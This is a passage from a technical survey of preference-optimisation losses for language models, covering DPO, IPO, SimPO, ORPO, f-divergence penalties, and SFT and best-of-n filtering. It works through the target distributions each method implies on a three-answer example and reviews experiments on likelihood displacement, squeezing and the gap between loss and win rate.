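where s(y) is the average win probability of an answer minus one half. Minimising it raises the probability of answers that win more than half of their comparisons and lowers that of the rest. The second term is a regulariser that does not involve the preference labels. For each pair of answers, it measures the KL divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the first answer. If the average covers all possible answers, this term is zero only at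 the reference model.

Ordinary DPO computes the regulariser only for the recorded pairs, so it leaves B's probability undetermined. Guo and colleagues show that restoring the full regulariser determines it, provided that an optimum exists. The ratio of B's probability to its reference probability must then be higher than A's ratio and lower than C's. Since nobody can list all possible answers, their method, PRO, treats all answers outside the dataset as a single answer, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the recorded answers. PRO performed at least as well as DPO in their experiments.

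*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the RLHF objective. It proves that the same DPO loss follows if the KL penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. Under that weaker objective, moving probability to an answer outside the dataset is not penalised. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as every answer in it, each answer in the dataset ends up with at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference probability.

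If the judges in the example compared only A and B, the weaker objective at β = 1 would give A, B and C probabilities of 0.05, 0.06 and 0.90. That model minimises the DPO loss just as well as the RLHF target does. The missing probability goes to the best answer only by luck, because the comparisons contain no information about C.

When labels are one-sided and answers are also missing from the data, the loss constrains the model even less. Fisch and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a model minimises the loss by giving every loser a probability of zero and every winner any probability above zero, so nearly all of the probability can go to text that appears nowhere in the data. They also analyse a model that ignores word order and prove that training steadily lowers an upper bound on the winner's probability. The probability moves to text that repeats the word that most distinguishes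 the winner from the loser. If "the cat sat" beats "the dog sat", the model ends up favouring "cat cat cat".

### Likelihood displacement

In practice, preferred answers often lose probability during DPO training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while the loss improves. The displacement is benign if the probability moves to answers that are about as good, such as a paraphrase of the preferred answer, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

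Their simplest experiment used a single prompt that asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens and then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. They repeated this ten times for each pair of answers.

| Model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Probability of the preferred answer | Tokens that gained |
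|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | mainly variants of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of No and Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of Sure; Maybe, No, Never |

The second number in each case is the lowest average that the preferred answer reached. In the first row, training a model to say "No" rather than "Never" made it say "Yes". The displacement in the third row is mostly harmless, because the model still agrees and only the capitalisation or spacing changes. Displacement also occurred without the initial fine-tuning and with IPO in place of DPO.

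Razin and colleagues trace the reversal to how a network represents tokens. Each token has a vector, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the network's internal state. A DPO step moves the state in the direction of the winner's vector minus the loser's, so the logits rise most for tokens whose vectors align best with this difference.

A made-up example with two coordinates shows the effect. The first coordinate represents negation and the second represents how common a reply is. Let "No" be (1, 1), "Never" (2, 0) and "Yes" (−1, 1). Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (−1, 1). A step in this direction lowers the logit of "Never" by 2, leaves that of "No" unchanged and raises that of "Yes" by 2. The subtraction has removed most of the meaning that "No" and "Never" share.

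For longer answers, the theory predicts more displacement when the model's internal states for the preferred and rejected answers are similar. Razin and colleagues turned this into a similarity score, CHES, and tested it by training on subsets of 512 comparisons from UltraFeedback. The higher a subset's score, the more the probability of preferred answers fell, as predicted. With low-scoring pairs, that probability rose. The choice of pairs can therefore prevent displacement without changing the DPO loss.

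The most worrying result is that DPO training meant to make models refuse unsafe prompts made them refuse less often. The researchers sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt from models that already refused most of them, then ran DPO with refusals preferred to non-refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the training mostly compared one refusal with another. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%.

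Still, DPO has made many models better at following general instructions, and Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign in that setting. Displacement is riskier when only a few answers are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several groups found DPO tends to weaken models' performance in mathematics and reasoning, where most alternatives to a correct answer are wrong.

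### Squeezing

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) study a related effect that bears more directly on sharpness, which they call squeezing. When training lowers the probability of a rejected token, most of the lost probability goes to whichever token was already the most likely.

The cause is the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities. A gradient step against one token lowers its logit and raises each other token's logit in proportion to that other token's current probability. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the third. One step of size 1 changes the probabilities to 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. The second token loses about half of its probability, although no judge rejected it.

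The effect is stronger when the distribution is already sharp and when the rejected token is already unlikely. Both conditions are common in offline training, where a fixed dataset often contains answers that the current model would rarely write. On-policy answers tend to be more likely because they come from the model itself, and Ren and Sutherland suggest this is one reason on-policy DPO often does better. In their offline experiments, every answer they tracked lost probability during DPO, including answers similar to the preferred ones.

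The upward push on the preferred answer can only partly offset squeezing. If both answers were single tokens with separately adjustable logits, the upward and downward pushes would cancel for every other token, and the preferred answer could only become more likely. But long answers share a context only up to the first token that differs. After that, the downward pushes on the rejected answer's tokens act on distributions that aren't used to generate the preferred answer. Squeezing can therefore make a trained model's distribution much narrower than the one its loss targets, so a narrow DPO model is weak evidence of a narrow target.

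Later experiments reproduced the pattern in small models. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes it in Pythia-410M, trained on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons. Preferred and rejected responses could both lose probability while high-confidence output gained it, and the probability of already unlikely text fell disproportionately. Luo, Deng and colleagues isolated the mechanism in a three-class classifier in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). They trained it to choose the first class, then lowered the probability of the second. The third class also lost probability, and only the first gained.

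### Remedies for displacement and squeezing

The most common way to keep preferred answers from becoming less likely is to add the ordinary next-token loss on those answers. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) lists Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron among the models trained this way. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that such a term largely suppressed the decline in the probability of preferred answers, but the study had no comparison run without the term.

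The added term also changes the target. Suppose again that judges compare only A and C. B never wins, so any probability on B raises the next-token loss without improving the DPO loss, and the combined optimum gives B zero probability, however small the added term. C's share then lies between 62%, the value that DPO implies, and 80%, its share of the wins. Excluding the missing answer protects against gibberish but reduces variety if that answer was good.

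Razin and colleagues compared this remedy with filtering the data. In the refusal experiment, the added term prevented the fall in refusals, but keeping only the 5% of comparisons with the lowest similarity scores raised refusals further. Discarding 95% of the data is practical for a narrow task but much less so for general training. The method in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* instead keeps pairs with a small margin between winner and loser and trains on them separately.

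Other recent remedies change the loss or the update. Pipano and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one that becomes effectively stronger for an answer as that answer's probability falls. Their loss, SquaredPO, reduced displacement in Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a summarisation task and performed about as well as DPO. Luo and colleagues keep the loss unchanged but compute each gradient after a small trial change to the output layer, which steers training away from sharply curved regions of the loss. In GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, this raised the probability of preferred answers and stopped the probability of the model's most confident answers from rising, with almost no extra computation.

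Making the preferred answers in the data more probable does not always improve a model. Shi and colleagues trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and a third loss, and found that the models that gave these answers the highest probability were often not the ones that a reward model scored highest. Slightly lower probabilities tended to go with more diverse output and better results on new prompts, up to a point. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that pushing down rejected answers may help DPO generalise better than fine-tuning on good answers alone, although the effect on win rate was ambiguous. A remedy that only maximises the probability of the preferred answers could therefore remove some of DPO's benefit.

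### Why a lower loss can mean a lower win rate

Zhang and Ranganath prove by counterexample that improving the DPO loss need not improve the win rate. They give two separate reasons.

The DPO loss averages over recorded pairs, while the win rate averages over the model's current responses. A model can rank every recorded pair correctly and still give most of its probability to a bad answer outside the data. Sampling the pairs from the starting model does not solve this, because the model's output changes during training.

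The second reason applies even when developers draw fresh answers throughout training and know the judges' exact preferences. The DPO loss measures how well the implicit rewards predict the judges' choices, and a model can predict them better while giving good answers less often. Zhang and Ranganath consider three answers where judges prefer the first to the second 90% of the time and the second to the third 60% of the time. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 has a lower loss than one that gives them 0.8, 0.001 and 0.199, even though the latter produces the judges' favourite eight times as often. The latter's loss is high because it has cut the second answer's probability far more than the third's, which implies a strong preference for the third over the second that the judges don't have.

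The KL penalty doesn't account for the mismatch either. In the same setting, Zhang and Ranganath compare two further models:

| Probabilities of the three answers | DPO loss | Win rate against the starting model | Reverse KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.07, 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| 0.56, 0.43, 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

The first model has the lower loss, yet it wins slightly less often and has moved slightly further from the starting model. The differences are small, but they disprove the claim that a lower loss must improve at least one of the two quantities in the RLHF objective. DPO and RLHF still have the same optimum when the conditions hold. The counterexamples concern the models that training produces before it reaches that optimum, and developers nearly always stop at one of those.

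Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend choosing checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training, by win rate rather than by loss. To measure win rate, developers sample answers from each checkpoint on prompts outside the training set, and judges compare them with answers from a fixed opponent. The results of Shi and colleagues support this advice. In their DPO and IPO runs, very large gaps between winners and losers often coincided with falling win probability, especially after about 1,000 steps. They also identify two warning signs that don't require a judge, both based on the model's ten most likely next tokens: a fall in the entropy of these tokens, particularly after a rise, and a fall in their total probability.

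Win rate does not measure variety, so developers who draw several answers per prompt can also estimate the collision probability from them and use it to choose among checkpoints with similar win rates.

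## Bounded preference scores and other penalties

RLHF and DPO share a target because they maximise the same reward under the same KL penalty. Changing either the reward or the penalty changes the target, even when the labels are perfect and cover every answer.

### Scoring the win probability

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, replace the reward with a function of the probability of winning a comparison. Their objective is

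J(π) = E[h(P(y beats y′))] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where the model supplies y, a fixed comparison distribution μ supplies y′, and h is any function that never decreases. Since μ is fixed, each answer has a fixed average score, which takes the place of the reward in the earlier derivation. The target is therefore

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(E[h(P(y beats y′))] / β),

with the average now over y′ alone.

If h is the logit, log(q/(1−q)), and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the score of a comparison is r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ subtracts the same constant from every reward, so the target is the same as in RLHF. If h is the identity, the score is the average win probability w, which gives the IPO target. Zhang and Ranganath study the same family for any strictly increasing h, including the logarithm. The table gives three targets for the running example at β = 0.1, with the reference model as the opponent.

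| Score h(q) | A | B | C | Effective number of answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit (RLHF) | 0.000002 | 0.0015 | 0.9985 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Logarithm | 0.004 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 1.2 | 0.68 |
| Identity (IPO) | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 1.9 | 0.64 |

Without a penalty, the three rows would be the same. Zhang and Ranganath prove that under the Bradley–Terry model, every strictly increasing h has the same optimum when there is no penalty. Here, that optimum is a model that always answers C. The choice of h matters because it sets how much a better answer is worth relative to the penalty.

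Much of the difference between the logit and the identity is scale. C's score exceeds A's by 1.39 under the logit and by 0.31 under the identity. RLHF with β = 0.45 would give 0.08, 0.22 and 0.70, almost exactly the IPO target at β = 0.1. Near even odds, the logit is four times as steep as the identity, so switching from RLHF to IPO with the same β makes the penalty roughly four times stronger.

Changing β cannot reproduce the difference between how the logit and the identity treat near-certain preferences. Under the logit, raising a win probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to the score as raising it from 0.50 to 0.91. Under the identity, the first increase adds 0.009 and the second adds 0.41. Average win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the IPO tilt can favour one answer over another by a factor of at most exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and e¹⁰⁰ at β = 0.01. A bounded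 score therefore prevents infinite ratios, but it doesn't guarantee variety when the penalty is weak. At β = 0.01, the IPO target in the example gives C all but about one part in two million of the probability.

When the Bradley–Terry model doesn't hold, h can also change which answer is best. Suppose answer A beats one opponent 99.9% of the time and another 30% of the time, while answer B beats each of them 80% of the time. If the two opponents are equally common, B has the higher average win probability (0.80 against 0.65), but A has the higher average logit (3.0 against 1.4) because of its one near-certain win.

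The IPO target depends on the opponents even when the Bradley–Terry model is exact. If nearly every answer in the comparisons is gibberish with a strength of 0.01, A, B and C have average win probabilities of about 0.990, 0.995 and 0.998. At β = 0.1, the odds of C against A rise only from 0.40 in the reference model to 0.43 in the IPO target, while in the RLHF target they are about 420,000 whatever the opponents are. IPO therefore needs comparisons among good answers to tell them apart. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) chooses IPO for its analysis because the formula for the target separates the effect of the sampled opponents from that of the reference model.

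Zhang and Ranganath also used reinforcement learning to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with each of the three scores on Anthropic's dialogue data and on OpenAssistant, a public set of ranked conversations. No score was consistently best. With a Bradley–Terry reward model and β = 0.1, the logit reached a win rate of 69% and the identity 70% on Anthropic's data, while on OpenAssistant they reached 67% and 54%. These win rates measure quality, not whether a bounded score gives more varied output.

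### The IPO loss

To train on recorded comparisons, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues start from the log-odds of the target. Define the gap between two answers as

g(y₁, y₂) = log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)).

At the IPO target, every gap equals (w(y₁) − w(y₂))/β. A developer could fit these values by least squares, but doesn't know w. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the developer can replace the difference in w with a single label, which is 1 if the first answer won and 0 if it lost. The substitution changes the average squared error only by a constant, provided both answers are independent draws from μ.

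Each comparison then supplies two data points. In the order winner, loser, the gap should be 1/β, and in the order loser, winner, it should be 0. The average of the two squared errors is

½[(g − 1/β)² + g²] = (g − 1/(2β))² + constant,

where g is the gap between winner and loser. The IPO loss is therefore

L(π) = E[(log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) − 1/(2β))²].

Now take a single pair in which judges prefer the first answer with probability p. The loss is p(g − 1/(2β))² + (1−p)(g + 1/(2β))², and setting its derivative to zero gives

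g = (p − ½)/β.

DPO's gap for the same pair is log(p/(1−p))/β. The table shows how much each loss multiplies the reference odds of the preferred answer at β = 0.1.

| Judges who prefer the first answer | IPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.7 | 58 |
| 80% | 20 | 1 million |
| 99% | 134 | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 100% | 148 | infinite |

The last row shows the main purpose of IPO, which is to limit the gap even when every judge agrees. The gap then stops at 1/(2β), so a larger β makes it smaller. If two answers start out equally likely and every judge prefers the same one, that answer ends up with a probability of 0.993 at β = 0.1 and 0.62 at β = 1.

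Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this with three answers and a uniform reference model. They labelled each pair once, preferring the first answer to the other two and the second to the third, and ran 18,000 training steps with ten random seeds. DPO learned to always give the first answer at every β they tried, while IPO still gave the other answers some of the time when β was large. The formula for the IPO target predicts probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 at β = 1, and 0.96, 0.03 and 0.001 at β = 0.1. The experiment confirms the mathematics when training can adjust each probability directly, but it did not involve a language model.

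With more than two answers, the minimum of the IPO loss equals the general target if both answers in each pair are drawn independently from μ and μ covers exactly the answers the reference model can produce. Many datasets break the first condition, for instance by pairing the highest-rated answer with a random worse one. The minimum is then a different compromise between the ideal gaps for each pair, because the gaps from A to B and from B to C generally don't sum to the gap from A to C. In the example, (p − ½) is 1/6 for B over A and 1/6 for C over B, but 0.30 rather than 1/3 for C over A. If judges compared only A with B and B with C, the optimal probabilities of A, B and C at β = 0.1 would be 0.06, 0.21 and 0.73 instead of 0.08, 0.23 and 0.69.

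Breaking the second condition is more serious. If judges compare only A and C, the IPO loss fixes the ratio of their probabilities but, like the DPO loss, leaves B's probability undetermined. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar example with infinitely many optima. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) also criticises IPO for controlling the ratio of two answers' probabilities but not how far either one moves from the reference model. IPO therefore corrects DPO's behaviour with one-sided labels but not its behaviour when some answers are missing from the comparisons.

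The finite gap can also be too small to reverse the reference model's ranking. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference model favours the losing answer by more than 1/(2β) in log-odds, a model with zero IPO loss still gives that answer the higher probability. In the example at β = 1, the optimum gives C only 0.66 times the probability of A, even if every judge prefers C. This may suit someone who distrusts a single label, but a developer who wants training to put the preferred answer first needs a smaller β.

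### Replacing the KL penalty

The other way to change the target is to keep the reward and measure distance from the reference model differently. Most of the alternatives are f-divergences. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, give the standard definition, which in this notation is

D_f(π‖π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y) f(u(y)), with u(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The ratio u(y) is the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability. To find the target, maximise E[r(y)] − β D_f subject to the probabilities adding up to one. For every answer with a positive probability, this gives

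r(y) − β f′(u(y)) = λ,

where the constant λ makes the total equal one. Solving for u gives the tilt. The usual reverse KL penalty has f(u) = u log u, whose derivative contains a logarithm, so its tilt is exponential. Other choices of f give tilts of other shapes.

The forward KL penalty, KL(π_ref‖π), has f(u) = −log u and f′(u) = −1/u. Its target is

π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)),

with λ slightly above the highest reward. In the example at β = 0.1, λ is about 1.408, and the target gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.04, 0.04 and 0.92. A keeps a probability of about one in 28, compared with one in 420,000 under reverse KL. An answer whose reward is Δ below the best keeps at most β/Δ times its reference probability, so the probability of weaker answers shrinks in proportion to β instead of exponentially. The target is still concentrated, with 1.2 effective answers.

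The table adds two more penalties. Chi-squared here means half the average squared difference between u and 1. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the mean of the KL divergences from π and π_ref to the average of the two distributions. For small departures from the reference model, it is a quarter as large as the others, so its row uses β = 0.4 and the other rows use 0.1. The last column shows the effect of adding a fourth answer, D, with a reference probability of one in a million and a reward 0.1 higher than C's.

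| Penalty | Tilt u | A | B | C | D, if added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | proportional to exp(r/β) | 0.000002 | 0.0015 | 0.9985 | 0.00001 |
| Forward KL | β/(λ − r) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Chi-squared | 1 + (r − λ)/β, or 0 if negative | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.000006 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 1/(2 exp(2(λ − r)/β) − 1) | 0.0004 | 0.008 | 0.99 | 0.69 |

The forward KL target gives 73% of the probability to D, an answer that the reference model almost never produces and that is only slightly better than C, even though forward KL has a reputation for covering many answers. The penalty averages over the reference model's answers, so it is large when common answers disappear but barely rises when a rare one becomes much more likely. So if a faulty reward model overrates a rare answer, the forward KL target moves most of its probability to that answer, provided that training finds it.

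Chi-squared does the reverse. Its tilt is linear, and no answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1 + (r − r̄)/β, where r̄ is the reference model's average reward. In the example, this limit is about ten for C, which starts at 0.2 and so needs to grow only fivefold to take all the probability. The three-answer example makes chi-squared look sharper than it would be in practice, because long answers from a real language model have tiny reference probabilities, and the same limit would force the target to spread over a very large number of them.

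Under every f-divergence penalty, the factor that multiplies an answer's reference probability depends on the answer only through its reward. Answers with equal reward therefore keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference model, as they do under KL. Making their probabilities equal still requires changing the reward, as MARA does.

The general formula also yields offline losses. Since r(y) = β f′(u(y)) + λ, the constant λ cancels in the difference between two answers' rewards. Replacing DPO's implicit reward with β f′(u) therefore gives a version of DPO for each penalty that leaves every compared answer with some probability. The displacement-resistant losses of Pipano and colleagues extend this idea to non-convex functions f.

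### A forward KL penalty is not a forward KL fit

Adding a forward KL penalty to the reward is different from fitting the model to the RLHF target by forward KL. Fitting means minimising KL(π*‖π), where π* is the exponentially tilted distribution. A flexible model reaches zero divergence only at π*, which gives C 99.85% in the example. With the forward KL penalty, C gets 92%.

The gradients of the two objectives also differ. A forward KL fit raises the log-probability of answers drawn from π*. The penalised objective combines reward maximisation on the model's own answers with next-token training, weighted by β, on answers from the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues make the general point that the gradient of reward maximisation with a forward KL penalty is not a forward KL gradient.

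Developers can also apply a forward KL penalty without intending to. Training code usually estimates the divergence from sampled tokens, and GRPO uses an estimator known as K3, which for each token is

π_ref/π − 1 − log(π_ref/π).

*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) explains that the average value of K3 is the reverse KL divergence, but differentiating it in the usual way gives the gradient of forward KL. For one-token answers, training with K3 in the loss therefore moves the model toward β π_ref/(λ − r), even though the logged penalty correctly estimates reverse KL. For longer answers, GRPO applies the penalty token by token to text from the current model, so the formula for whole answers no longer holds exactly.

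### Measured effects of other divergences

Li and colleagues tested several divergences on tasks with checkable answers. Before training, they sampled eight answers per prompt from the starting model. On prompts that it nearly always solved, training minimised only the divergence from the starting model. On the remaining prompts, training maximised the reward with no penalty.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained to write database queries in SQL. Pass@16 is the percentage of problems for which at least one of 16 samples is correct. The model was trained on Bird, and Spider is a different SQL benchmark. The last column averages Pass@k, with k between 8 and 64, over six mathematics benchmarks.

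| Training | Bird, single answer | Bird, Pass@16 | Spider, Pass@16 | Mathematics, Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On the benchmark used for training, forward and reverse KL gave nearly the same Pass@16. On other tasks, forward KL and Jensen–Shannon preserved far more of the original model's ability than reverse KL did. α-divergences, a family between the two directions of KL, scored between 56.6 and 58.8 on mathematics. When Li and colleagues instead trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, average Pass@k was 68.0 with reverse KL, 70.4 with forward KL and 70.7 with Jensen–Shannon. They did not include chi-squared in these comparisons.

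Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to reverse KL being mode-seeking, which they say pushes a model towards a single solution. The targets do not support this explanation for equally rewarded answers, because the ratio between those answers is the same under every penalty in the comparison. Rehearsal, which Li and colleagues also propose, is a simpler explanation. The forward KL term in their method amounts to next-token training on the starting model's correct answers, so the model keeps training on what it could already do. Pass@k also counts problems solved rather than distinct solutions, so a model with one reliable method per problem can score well.

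In a variation closer to an ordinary penalised objective, the researchers applied both the reward and the Jensen–Shannon term to all prompts. Coverage improved, with Pass@16 on Bird rising to 76.6, above the starting model, but the model learned less from the reward, and single-answer accuracy fell to 57.4, below plain GRPO.

Huang and colleagues found that a Jensen–Shannon penalty did not reliably prevent collapse. Their theorem on concentration under large reward gaps applies to both Jensen–Shannon and KL penalties. In their experiments, models trained using GRPO with a Jensen–Shannon penalty could also lose accuracy abruptly late in training. Changing the divergence can help a model retain abilities, but it does not make up for a weak penalty.

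### Losses without a reference model

Some losses drop the reference model, which saves memory because there is no second model to run during training. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the two best known, SimPO (simple preference optimisation) and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation).

SimPO replaces DPO's implicit reward with the average log-probability per token:

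L(π) = −E[log σ(β log π(y_w)/|y_w| − β log π(y_l)/|y_l| − γ)],

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer and γ is a margin. If γ is zero, the Bradley–Terry model holds and the comparisons cover every answer, the target has an exact form:

π*(y) = exp(|y| (r(y) − λ)/β).

For one-token answers at β = 1, the example gives probabilities of 0.14, 0.29 and 0.57, the same as reward maximisation with only an entropy bonus. For longer answers, the target distribution also depends on length, because two equally good answers have the same average log-probability per token. If that average corresponds to a probability of one half per token, a ten-token answer has a probability of about one in a thousand and a twenty-token answer about one in a million, regardless of the probabilities the starting model gave them.

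This formula fails when SimPO's margin is positive, as it normally is. With one-token answers, β = 1 and γ = 1, the loss for C against A alone is lowest at odds of 8.6 to 1, although judges prefer C by only 4 to 1. The best odds are 3.3 to 1 both for C against B and for B against A, which together imply 11 to 1 for C against A. No distribution gives all three pairs their best odds, so the optimum depends on how often each pair occurs in the data. Raheja and Pochhi list the margin as SimPO's form of regularisation, but in this calculation it makes the target distribution sharper. When all the labels for a pair favour the same answer, the loss still pushes the gap between the two answers to infinity, as in DPO.

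ORPO's loss is the sum of the ordinary next-token loss on winning answers and a weighted term that compares the winner's odds with the loser's, where an answer with probability q has odds q/(1−q). For one-token answers in the example, the comparison term alone is lowest at probabilities of 0.19, 0.32 and 0.49. The next-token term alone is lowest at 0.39, 0.33 and 0.28 if both answers in each pair come from the reference model. The optimum for the full loss is a compromise that depends on the comparison term's weight and has no simple formula. Any answer that never wins gets zero probability, because both terms push its probability down.

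Training with either method usually starts from a capable model, and a short run will stay close to that model because it takes few steps. Neither loss has a term that would pull the model back if further training moved it away.

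## Training on preferred samples only

The simplest way to use comparisons is to discard the losing answers and run next-token training on the winners. This method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on preferred samples, needs no reward model, no reference model in memory and no β. Next-token training fits the model to the distribution of its training data, which here is the distribution of winning answers.

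### Deriving the target

Suppose both answers in each pair are independent draws from the reference model. The chance that the first answer is y and wins is π_ref(y) w(y), where w is the average win probability against the reference model. The second answer has the same chance. Exactly one of the two wins, so the distribution of winners is

π*(y) = 2 π_ref(y) w(y).

Training on preferred samples only tilts the distribution by a factor of 2w(y). In the three-answer example, where w is 0.39 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.70 for C, the target probabilities are 0.39, 0.33 and 0.28. A remains the most likely answer although judges like it least. The effective number of answers rises from 2.6 to 2.9.

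Since the win rate w cannot exceed 1, one round of this training can at most double an answer's reference probability, however good the answer is, but it can reduce that probability by any factor. For example, an answer that wins 1% of its comparisons ends up with 2% of its reference probability. One round can therefore remove gibberish, but it can't make a rare excellent answer common.

The gentle tilt also limits the loss of variety. If the reference model gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, matching the judges' ranking, the SFT target would be 0.12, 0.27 and 0.61, and the effective number of answers would fall from 2.6 to 2.2. Reward maximisation with β = 1 would lower it to 1.8. In the original example, the KL-penalised target comes close to the SFT target only when β is about 2.4, a far stronger penalty than developers normally use.

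### Why varied candidates matter

Zhang and Ranganath prove an exact formula for the improvement. The win rate of the target against the reference model is the average of w over the target:

Σ π*(y) w(y) = 2 Σ π_ref(y) w(y)² = 2 E[w²],

where the average E runs over the reference model's answers. The mean of w is one half, because the reference model wins half of its comparisons with itself. The average of a square is the variance plus the squared mean, so

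win rate = 2 (Var[w] + 1/4) = 0.5 + 2 Var[w].

In the example the variance is 0.0148 and the win rate is 0.5296, against a maximum of 0.70.

The variance in the formula measures differences in quality. A model gains nothing from this training if its answers are all equally good, whether it rewords the same essay or always gives the same answer. A developer can raise the variance by sampling candidates that differ in how much judges like them, for instance by prompting with several kinds of instructions.

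The average of w² is the chance that one answer beats two random opponents. At most one of any three answers can beat both of the others, so this chance is at most one third and the win rate is at most two thirds. The win rate would reach two thirds only if the judges never contradicted a strict ranking and the model almost never gave the same answer twice.

### Stricter filters and best-of-n

A developer can keep fewer answers and choose them more carefully. Let a(y) be the average chance that an answer survives the filter. The target is then π_ref(y) a(y), rescaled to a total of one, and Zhang and Ranganath show that its win rate is

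0.5 + Cov[a, w] / E[a].

The gain is larger when the filter follows the judges' preferences closely and when it keeps few answers. Suppose three judges vote independently on each pair and the developer keeps the winner only if all three agree. About a third of the pairs pass, and the target distribution becomes 0.22, 0.34 and 0.44.

Best-of-n sampling is a common filter of this kind. A developer draws n answers to a prompt from the reference model, scores them with a reward model and keeps the best. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact distribution of the kept answer:

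π_n(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

Here F(y) is the probability that a random answer from the reference model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. The formula holds because the best of n answers scores no higher than y only if all n of them do. In the example with n = 4 and an error-free ranking, the best draw is A only if all four draws are A, which has probability 0.5⁴, or 0.06. The best draw is B with probability 0.8⁴ − 0.5⁴, or 0.35, and C with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or 0.59.

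No answer can become more than n times as likely, which generalises the limit of two for pairs. But the result depends heavily on how reliably the selector picks the best answer. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a person who chooses among K candidates with probabilities proportional to their Bradley–Terry strengths. With K = 2, this is the ordinary winner of a pair. With K = 4, the target in the example is nearly uniform, because the person still often picks A.

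| Answers kept for training | A | B | C | Effective number of answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (reference model) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.6 | 0.50 |
| Winner of a pair | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 2.9 | 0.53 |
| Winner of a pair, three judges agree | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 2.8 | 0.58 |
| Chosen from 4 by a Bradley–Terry judge | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 3.0 | 0.55 |
| Best of 4, error-free ranking | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 2.1 | 0.63 |
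| Best of 16, error-free ranking | 0.00002 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.70 |

As the number of candidates grows, the target approaches C alone if the ranking is error-free. With a Bradley–Terry judge, it approaches 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42, because a very large batch contains the answers in their reference proportions and the judge reweights them by strength. Ferbach and colleagues point out that this limit is the RLHF target with β = 1.

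Reward models make mistakes, and a larger n gives those mistakes more chances to affect which answer is selected. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure a reward model's error by how often it misorders two typical answers. They prove that, under this measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for win rate, but that with too large an n it can still select answers that score well only because of the reward model's mistakes.

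### Best-of-n and the KL-penalised target

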